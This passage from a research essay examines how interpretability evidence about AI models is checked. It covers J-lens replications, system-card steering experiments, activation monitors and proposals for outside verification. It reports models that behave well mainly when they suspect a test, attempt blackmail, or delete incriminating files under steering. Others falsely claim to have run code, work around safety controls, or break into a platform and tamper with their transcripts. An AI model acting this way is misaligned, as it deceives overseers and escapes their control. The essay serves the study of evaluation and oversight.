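| Compare the lens directions across layers | Three clear groups of layers in Sonnet 4.5 | Four or five groups, less clear |
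| Find intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | J-lens beat older methods | Replicated |
| Find a concept that a passage suggests | J-lens beat older methods | Poor scores, but Nanda counted it as a success |
| Swap the intermediate step in a two-step question | Worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Find planned rhymes and steps in arithmetic | J-lens beat older methods | Failed |

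Nanda concluded that the core claims had replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the lens reads meaningful concepts in the middle of a model, but it is generous for the claim about working memory. The experiments Nanda found especially persuasive in Anthropic's evidence, on rhymes, arithmetic and two-step questions, are the ones that failed or gave an ambiguous result on Qwen.

A model could complete the two-step question "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first identifying France and then looking up its capital. It could also combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without an intermediate step. On Claude, the difference in depth between the two swaps is evidence against this second explanation. On Qwen, swapping the answer was always more effective, so the second explanation remains possible. Nanda suspected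 that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need two steps.

In a finding that Anthropic had not reported, the team also saw single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appear in Qwen's readout when a sentence was ambiguous. When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen tended to miss puns. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with praise for the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda called the finding preliminary. Merely removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and steering hard enough to change an answer can disrupt a model in other ways.

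Nanda had a more specific doubt about one of Anthropic's safety experiments. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. Claude then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. They concluded that recognising the test had helped to restrain it. Nanda pointed out that removing these directions may only stop Claude from writing the words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected part of the effect to be real, because Claude had never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it didn't mention a test. Banning the words from Claude's output without changing its activations would be a useful control.

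### Why a failed replication is weak evidence

Nanda thought the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to his team's mistakes or to Qwen's weaker abilities. A simple calculation shows why such failures are weak evidence.

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that a model holds planned rhymes in its J-space. If the claim is true, a quick replication might still fail half the time, because the test questions are too hard, the code has a bug or the new model works differently. If the claim is false, the replication might fail 90% of the time and succeed by accident in the rest. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

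(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%

The reader should doubt the claim more than before, but has no reason to reject it. A success would have been more informative, raising the probability to 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%.

A second failure independent of the first would reduce the 36% to about 24%. This one should reduce it by less, because the same team ran the poetry and arithmetic tests with the same lens on the same model, so a single mistake could have spoiled both.

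Failing a better test is stronger evidence against a claim. If Nanda's team had first shown that Qwen plans its rhymes, and had checked the code on a case with a known answer, a true claim might fail the test only 10% of the time. A failure would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 10%.

A failure on Qwen also counts more against the paper's title, which refers to "language models" in general, than against its measurements of Claude.

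### Erik Hoel's objections

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher who was not one of Anthropic's commentators, published a much harsher assessment in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). Hoel suspects that hints of consciousness help Anthropic attract staff and make customers attached to Claude. Hoel has an interest too, and discloses it. Hoel's project, Bicameral Labs, aims to develop better theories of consciousness.

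Hoel thinks the paper is unlikely ever to go through peer review, and its suggested citation lists the *Transformer Circuits Thread* as the journal. The invited reviewers raised doubts in public and prompted new experiments. A journal referee who shared Hoel's concerns could have gone further and refused to accept the words "in Language Models" in the title until Anthropic had shown the layer structure in more models.

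The paper has 94 figures, and Hoel complains that nobody can respond to so much material in reasonable time. The commentaries support this complaint. Nanda concentrated on the experiments about reasoning and auditing, and the other two groups report no experiments of their own, so most of the paper rests on Anthropic's measurements alone. Some of the length comes from controls that critics would otherwise have had to ask for, so a shorter paper would not necessarily have been easier to trust.

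Hoel says Anthropic did not release enough for a full replication. This is correct for Claude. For example, the paper gives layers as percentages of the model's depth and omits the total number. The objection is much weaker for open models. Gurnee and colleagues released code for building and using the lens and the prompts from their main experiments, and the paper includes pseudocode and compares several versions of the method. Nanda reports that a coding agent with access to the paper reproduced the lens fairly well. His team also built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts and about an hour on eight high-end chips, but checked that one less carefully.

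Hoel's strongest empirical objection concerns the layer structure. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens directions in every pair of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks, which they interpreted as taking in the text, using the workspace and preparing the output. They show this sharp pattern for only one model. They acknowledge that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some other models, and that measuring only 25 evenly spaced layers made the transitions look sharper than they are.

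Hoel cites plots of open models, made by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, that don't show the three-block pattern. Hoel treats these as early results and not an exact replication, but Nanda's results in Qwen also differ from the pattern, showing four or five blurred groups. The three-block pattern may be specific to Sonnet 4.5 or to how Anthropic sampled its layers. Anthropic could partly resolve this by publishing the plots for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with every layer included.

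However, the spider experiment doesn't depend on sharp boundaries. A model could keep intermediate steps in a readable form even if the layers that hold them differ only gradually from the layers around them. Hoel's evidence therefore weakens the comparison with a distinct workspace more than it weakens the claim about working memory.

Hoel's main argument is that no experiment could refute a theory if its predictions and the evidence for it both come from reports, because the two could never disagree. The lens finds representations that a model is disposed to report, and people's reports are also the usual evidence of what they are conscious of. Hoel adds that the researchers excluded the final layers from the workspace, although those layers are closest to an actual report, and that they admit this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc".

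This is a serious objection to using the J-space to detect consciousness, but it applies less well to the narrower claims that Gurnee and colleagues make. They acknowledge that the link between the lens and verbal report follows partly from how they built the lens. But the experiments could have come out differently. The French swap might have made Claude continue the Spanish passage in French, or the spider swap might have had no effect on the number of legs Claude gave. Hoel anticipates this argument and says that anything a model can report will naturally be available for reasoning too. Butlin and colleagues disagree, and say that nobody could have taken the combination of effects for granted.

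A commenter on Hoel's essay, who works in AI, took a position between these two. They accepted that the lens recovers intermediate steps that the older method misses, but argued that any efficient network would store and reuse such steps, so calling them a global workspace adds nothing. Nanda thought the comparison had helped predict some of the results, but warned that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

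### A pre-registered test of the lens

Nanda expected the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour but unreliable at confirming them, and he expected many false positives. A reader who replied to his review had tested both expectations, using a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B from Neuronpedia. The reader had pre-registered the test, setting the standard for success before seeing the results.

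The test was to detect when a model had followed a hint in its prompt without mentioning it. On held-back examples, a detector based on the lens scored 0.746. A simple program that counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.690 from the text alone. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, and the reader concluded that the lens was "not yet proven better than word counter".

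To look for false positives, the reader removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so the detector had nothing real to find. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the reader described as chance. If guessing gives 0.5, as it does on the usual kind of score, the whole interval lies above chance. In that case, the detector may have picked up something about the questions themselves, such as which ones make a hint tempting to follow, and this could also explain part of its 0.746 score.

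## Interpretability evidence in reports on new models

Anthropic also reports interpretability findings in its system cards, the technical reports that AI companies publish about new models and how they tested them. A mistake in the global workspace paper would mislead other researchers. But system cards give the evidence for the company's judgement that a model is safe enough to release, so a mistake in one could help a dangerous model reach the public.

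Most of the evidence in these reports is about behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool behavioural tests by hiding its intentions. Anthropic's researchers therefore also look inside the model, partly to find out how far they can trust the behavioural results.

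### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests

The clearest example is Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, Claude received 100 prompts that each gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

This makes the perfect score hard to interpret. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognised 80 of the 100 tests, it would have only 20 chances to misbehave, and would still get a perfect score about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

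The researchers tried to suppress Claude's awareness by steering. They chose 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on such tests over the course of training. The other four vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of them, the researchers took the activations on a sentence describing an AI in a simulated test and subtracted those on a sentence describing an AI in an ordinary conversation:

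*v*(test) = *a*(simulated test) − *a*(ordinary conversation)

They then steered against one vector at a time, at every token, and ran the tests again. On the 100 prompts, steering against each of the 14 vectors made Claude less likely to mention a test, and steering against some of them made it misbehave. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of prompts and compared the results with those from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

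| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was still better behaved than its predecessor. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise stressed that the results did not show that the model was secretly misaligned.

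### How strong the Sonnet 4.5 evidence is

Chance can't explain the increase on the first test. The researchers steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones, and saw no misaligned actions. This also makes it unlikely that any large enough disturbance would have had the same effect.

However, a random feature probably has little to do with emails, evidence or deception, whereas the feature "Fake or suspicious content" might help Claude notice wrongdoing as well as tests. Anthropic considered a similar possibility, that its vectors mixed awareness of tests with ethics. It thought this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activated the features seemed to be about good or bad behaviour, but it could not rule it out. A better control would have used features for caution or suspicion that were unrelated to tests. The random features also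 matched the SAE features in size, but not the four vectors made from prompts.

The card's most striking example came from one of those four vectors, the one for testing. Claude played an assistant that had been sharing company secrets with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose it. Normally, Claude refused to delete the files. When the researchers suppressed the vector, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Claude had not mentioned a test in its normal response, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested can also affect what it does. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have just impaired its thinking. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that did not badly garble the output.

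The first test is weak evidence that Claude improved on Sonnet 4. If Claude misbehaves on 9 prompts out of 100, the true rate for prompts of that kind could be from about 5% to 16%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. The research sabotage test is much better evidence, since the gap between a few percent and more than 40% is far too large to be luck. Even in that test, Claude may have remained partly aware that it was being tested, so the experiment may understate how often it would misbehave in a real situation.

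The same problem affects another of Anthropic's comparisons. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved Claude's behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests. But almost every vector eliminated the earlier version's remarks about tests, and fewer did so in the final version. The result could therefore also mean that later training made Claude's awareness harder to remove.

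Anthropic's later blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens gave a similar result on the same model. Agreement between the two methods makes the basic finding more credible, though Anthropic ran both experiments.

Anthropic published this voluntarily, although it made the company's own perfect scores less impressive. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, called it "great work" in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It also fits with a change in what Anthropic reports. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, leaves out the full results of an older set of tests on blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Readers can judge this omission because Anthropic explained it. Haiku had often produced text saying that it recognised the tests, so the company no longer trusted the results to represent real situations.

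### From steering experiments to text readouts in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic began to rely more on tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the main one. It consists of two copies of the language model:

1. The first copy receives a vector of activations and writes a description of it.
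2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. They report that the descriptions still became more informative during training. They used the tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where it revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked their case studies with other methods.

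By the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had largely automated this work. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning and used the text tool to look for places where Claude's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed the groups.

In one case, Claude had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. At those words, the tool described Claude as never having run the experiment and inventing the story. In another, Claude gave sensible support to an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months, while the tool described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. Other groups of findings included cases where Claude seemed to decide on a harmful action before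 reasoning about it, or did something it internally represented as against the rules and then described it as routine.

Anthropic wrote that it had seen similar things in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. That conclusion is difficult to assess from the card. The section doesn't give the number of transcripts the investigator read or how often each pattern occurred. All the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. The browser-game transcript shows that Claude's statement was false, but readers can't confirm that Claude knew this. The tool is built from a language model, so it could have inferred from information about the conversation that no experiment had taken place, even if Claude hadn't used that fact.

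The Sonnet 4.5 card addressed a narrower question, but it reported success rates, controls and a test on which the method had no effect. The newer method can find problems that nobody thought to look for, but its results are harder to evaluate.

It is also unclear how much these findings influence a release. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in Claude's activations. Anthropic also doesn't state in the card's internal analysis what finding would have delayed the release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the November card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk judgements "and then we vibe". Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees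 that the risk from misalignment is still low.

### What an outsider would need to check the findings

To check these results, an outsider would need access to the model's activations, the prompts and the trained tools, as well as some account of the analyses that failed.

| Needed for a check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or activations | Unavailable | Unavailable |
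| Prompts | Contrasting pairs in full, test scenarios in excerpts | Excerpts from two conversations |
| Trained tools | Labels of the SAE features, but not the SAE | Training code, and trained text tools for open models only |
| Failed analyses | Some tests and vectors with no effect, but not every steering strength tried | None reported |

Outsiders could use the contrasting prompts to build similar vectors for an open-weight model such as Qwen, or use the published text tools on one. This would help to show whether the methods work. But a system card supports the release of one particular model, and Qwen's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is very weak evidence of whether Claude is safe.

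Outsiders also have little time to check the evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. Even if Anthropic allowed outsiders to reproduce its results, it might replace the model before they could finish a careful reproduction.

Anthropic added a list of changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. The changes included corrections to a wrong model name on several figures and an error in the description of a result. This is a better record of corrections than the induction heads page has. But readers and staff can find mistakes like these by reading the card, while a badly chosen steering vector would be much harder to catch.

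### What outside bodies have examined

Outside organisations test Claude before release, and Anthropic says their results contribute to its decisions. In the September card, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported findings consistent with Anthropic's view of how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Another partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Because these tests measure behaviour and ability, they can reveal problems Anthropic has missed, but they can't establish whether its account of Claude's internal states is right.

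The outside tester Apollo Research cautioned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to the model recognising tests, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Anthropic's steering experiments addressed this question, but Apollo did not check the experiments. Hua, an outside researcher, commented on them within days of the release, but could work only from what Anthropic had published.

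The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's documentation rather than its models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. A review of this kind can identify missing information, but can't establish whether the information in the card is correct.

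None of these organisations is reported to have rerun Anthropic's internal analyses. Even investigators with unusually good access may not look at activations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. James Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

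The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to edit them. METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden cases. Activations might have helped, but Henry acknowledges that current interpretability tools struggle with long tasks with many steps and a complicated environment, so it is uncertain how much more the investigators would have learned.

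### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic now also uses interpretability after a model is released. In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. He says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team is concerned that reading what models write will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

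A monitor has to be extremely accurate to work alone, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless completions. In a million completions, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more misbehaviour.

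In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". This seriously limits its use in release decisions, where the company most wants to know that the model isn't misaligned.

### Confidentiality and the critics' reply

Anthropic has a strong reason not to release the weights of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two models have the same weights, and the safeguards are separate, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Publishing every test prompt is less dangerous, but the prompts could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the tests. Detailed descriptions of a monitor could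 also help people or models to evade it. Olah's argument for reviewing each release is stronger here than for most interpretability papers.

Critics can accept all this and still ask for more. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to make clear what test result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next threshold for biological risk, though he does not ask for the weights. A similar request would be reasonable for interpretability. Anthropic could say how many transcripts it examined, how often each pattern appeared and which analyses failed. Those details seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. They might embarrass the company or help a competitor slightly, but those are much weaker reasons for secrecy when the evidence supports a claim about public safety.

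A company can also show confidential evidence to a few outsiders under restrictions. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle, since its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

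## Proposals for independent checking

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims that 12 model developers had made about performance, safety and reliability, and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers had released. Interpretability claims can be even harder to verify.

Researchers have proposed public review that continues after publication, dedicated replication teams, ordinary peer review, and controlled access to closed models. Outsiders can start public reviews and replication teams without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's consent to access a closed model.

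### Two refereed papers that disagreed

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two refereed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network. A permutation is a way of reordering a set of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and learns to name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

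Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the network instead eliminates wrong answers. In their account, one neuron might count against every answer that moves the first object to third place, and many such neurons together leave only the right answer.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had noticed real properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. For one type of matrix that the networks often learn, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This structure explains both earlier observations.

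Wu and colleagues also used a demanding test of whether an explanation lets a program guarantee the network's accuracy without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, and the departures can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the departures could reduce the lead by 6, the program can't guarantee the right answer.

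They applied this test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects:

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 14,400 pairs of permutations | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Use the explanation by Stander and colleagues | 0% | Not given |

The new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which turned out to work differently. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half the networks. They also caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against the older explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic when translating it into a program.

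Stander and colleagues supported their account of a small network with experiments in which they altered the network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the experiments provided little support for the account. A referee could have asked for this control, and the network is small enough for anyone to train.

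### A public platform for continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, want to supplement peer review with a public platform where people can comment on a result at any time. Researchers would also post work too small for a paper, such as a failed replication or a criticism of one plot. Much of this material is already scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where it is easily lost.

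Users would develop guidelines from what they learned. Early examples include running a method on a network with random weights, and testing it on randomly chosen cases as well as attractive ones. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which lists the minimum information researchers should report about certain gene experiments. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

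The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would lower its rating of the claims that depended on it and alert anyone following those claims. Yin and Steinhardt's 2025 result, for example, would have triggered a warning to readers of the induction heads paper.

I am less convinced by the proposal to calculate the ratings with language models and probabilistic logic. A number would look objective even though it depended on someone's judgement about which claims support which. Lan and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the scores as suggestions and would let researchers who disagree build their own maps of the same argument.

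Volunteers would do most of the reviewing, in return for a public record of their work that might help their careers. Critics would not need a company's permission to post, but the company could ignore them or refuse to supply materials. Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors obtain the exact model, code and random seeds, and discover that the study's measure of success had made unimportant components look important. Outside auditors could not do the same for a Claude paper because they could not obtain the model.

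The platform's usefulness depends on attracting active users, whom Lan and colleagues acknowledge they "have not gathered yet". Attracting them may be difficult because researchers get little credit for checking other people's work.

### What Second Look Research has replicated

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the field should reward independent verification at least as highly as discovery, and treat safety claims as provisional until other teams have tried to disprove them. Second Look Research is a small attempt to do something like this. Its summer fellowship, run through the University of Chicago's XLab, pays particular attention to papers that other work relies on, which Roe, one of the organisers, calls "load-bearing".

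The idea of independent checking goes back to a complaint that zroe1 (Roe) posted on LessWrong in *zroe1's Shortform*. Roe had found that a well-received safety paper was mostly false and looked convincing only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. Roe did not name the safety paper, so its authors could not reply.

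One reader said they would probably donate at least $100,000 to such an organisation. Another offered $250 for a good-faith replication of the unnamed paper and a further $250 if the result failed to replicate. The extra payment gives the replicator a reason to find a failure, though the offer required a third party to judge the outcome. A third reader supported more replication but worried that people would confuse fragile results, which depend on getting the details right, with false ones.

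One of the fellowship's replications concerns superposition, the subject of Anthropic's *Toy Models* paper. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argued that superposition makes networks easier to fool with small changes to their input, because changing one feature also disturbs others that overlap with it. Second Look's fellows reproduced the paper's three main claims in small networks: attacks exploited the overlaps, networks without superposition were much harder to fool, and attacks transferred better between networks whose features were arranged similarly.

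The exact figures differed, however. The table gives the share of inputs that networks with five dimensions still classified correctly under attack.

| Features per dimension | Original paper | Authors' released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

Second Look's networks did worse in the last three rows because its attack was stronger. The attack started from several random points, as the paper described, but the paper's released code omitted this step. A referee who read only the text could not have noticed the mismatch. The error did not overturn the conclusion, and the decline is more regular in Second Look's figures. ICML lists what appears to be a later version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

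The group has also repeated older experiments on newer models. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* reports that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for models such as GPT-5.5. Each rerun costs up to about $5,000 once the code works, but getting it to work can be hard because published code is sometimes incomplete or uses different settings from the paper. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering, so Roe's estimate of 10 to 25 hours per paper now looks optimistic. The group planned a pilot with one part-time undergraduate in autumn 2026.

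AI agents may reduce the cost of independent checking, but when an agent fails to replicate a result, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the result is at fault. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from multiple papers but failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident were sound. The developers disclose that some of the papers came from institutions whose commercial models they had used in the research. Using an agent built on Claude to check Anthropic's work would create a similar conflict of interest.

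### What a referee could do with a paper on a closed model

Some researchers at AI companies submit their work to refereed journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Its authors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and researchers from MIT and Harvard. The paper had been public since January, so readers did not have to wait for the referees. But because it is a survey, its publication doesn't show how a journal would handle experiments on a model that referees can't examine.

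Referees could still ask for missing controls, complete results and more modest wording. In the circuit-tracing work on Haiku, for example, a referee could have chosen 40 prompts after the researchers had settled on their method, and asked to see every graph. This would have prevented the researchers from choosing only prompts that suited the method. If 10 of the graphs had given a satisfying explanation, the true success rate on similar prompts would probably lie between about 14% and 40%. That range is wide, but it would be better evidence than the researchers' impression that the method worked about a quarter of the time.

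The referee would have to trust the company to run the tests correctly, and would be unlikely to find a bug in code they could not run. If the company refused a test on security grounds, an editor could require a narrower claim or an additional experiment on an open model. I think either would be better than excluding all research on closed models, since that would remove some of the most capable models from the refereed literature.

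Refereeing would place little burden on the company. Referees, who are usually unpaid, would do most of the work, and a paper as long as Anthropic's on the global workspace would need several of them. The company could also decline to submit the paper, or withdraw it from review and leave it on its own website.

### Supervised access to weights and activations

A post titled *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials of Lindsey's introspection experiment. In the discussion, one reader pointed out that the decisive test would have to use Claude, "but only someone at Anthropic could run it".

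Under supervised access, outsiders could run such tests without taking the weights away. They might work on the company's premises, or send code to its servers and receive the results after a security check. Software such as NNsight already lets researchers run interpretability experiments remotely. Outsiders could repeat Lindsey's original trials, then add the gaslight control with injections into Claude itself. They could also look for bugs in the code and try prompts the company had not chosen.

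*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) is insufficient for rigorous audits. But deeper access creates risks. The length of an activation vector reveals something about a model's size, which Anthropic has kept secret for some models. A visitor could also use steering to weaken a model's refusals and obtain dangerous information. The company could allow only approved prompts and release only summary statistics, but visitors would then be less likely to discover anything unexpected.

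The company would have to provide computing power and staff to supervise the work. Ideally, someone else would pay the visitors, so that they did not depend on the company whose results they were checking. The company could still refuse to admit them, restrict them to an old model, or block publication. Outsiders would have much more reason to trust the result if an agreement let the company remove secrets from the report but not unfavourable findings.

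Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators comes closest to this proposal. The plan would help check interpretability findings only if the evaluators could examine activations and had the time and expertise to do so.

### Cryptographic proofs about a secret model

A company could also prove that it ran a calculation on a particular model without revealing the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a way to do this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that someone performed a calculation correctly, and it keeps chosen inputs secret, in this case the weights.

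1. The company converts the model into a circuit, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the model on a set of test inputs and records the outputs.
3. For each input, it produces a proof that the secret weights give the recorded output. The proof includes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the weights did.
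4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone with the checking key can verify them. It can instead publish a combined proof of the overall score, which hides the individual outputs.
5. Users can later challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a model has one secret weight, 3, and multiplies its input by it. The company publishes the fingerprint of 3. When the input is 4, the company proves that a number with this fingerprint, multiplied by 4, gives 12. In a model this small, anyone could work out the weight from the answer. A large model's weights are harder to work out from its answers, but South and colleagues warn that competitors could use published answers to train a copy.

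The method might also work for interpretability experiments, because steering a model is arithmetic too. South and colleagues show how to prove the computation in only the second half of an image-generating model, starting from chosen internal values. In principle, Anthropic could prove in the same way that replacing Texas features with California features in Haiku raised the probability of "Sacramento" to 97%.

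The main practical obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token, so an experiment with 100 replies of 200 tokens each would need 20,000 proofs. The company could produce them in parallel after giving the answers. Checking the proofs takes much less computing power. They can also be small, and South and colleagues fit the proofs for a standard test set of handwritten digits into less than 100 megabytes. But their language-model demonstration used nanoGPT, which is designed to replicate GPT-2 and is tiny by current standards.

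Challenging answers at random would require fewer proofs than proving every answer. If a company secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Either the company or the challenger could pay for the proofs. A company might refuse to take part because the proofs reveal the general design of its model.

A valid proof also can't show that the company chose good prompts. South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical, and note that a high overall score for face recognition can hide worse results for some groups. A company could try 1,000 prompts and publish valid proofs for the ten that worked best. To prevent this, it could publish the fingerprint first and then let outsiders choose the prompts. The proofs would still not show that a feature labelled "Texas" represents Texas, or that a model's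 report of an injected thought is introspection.

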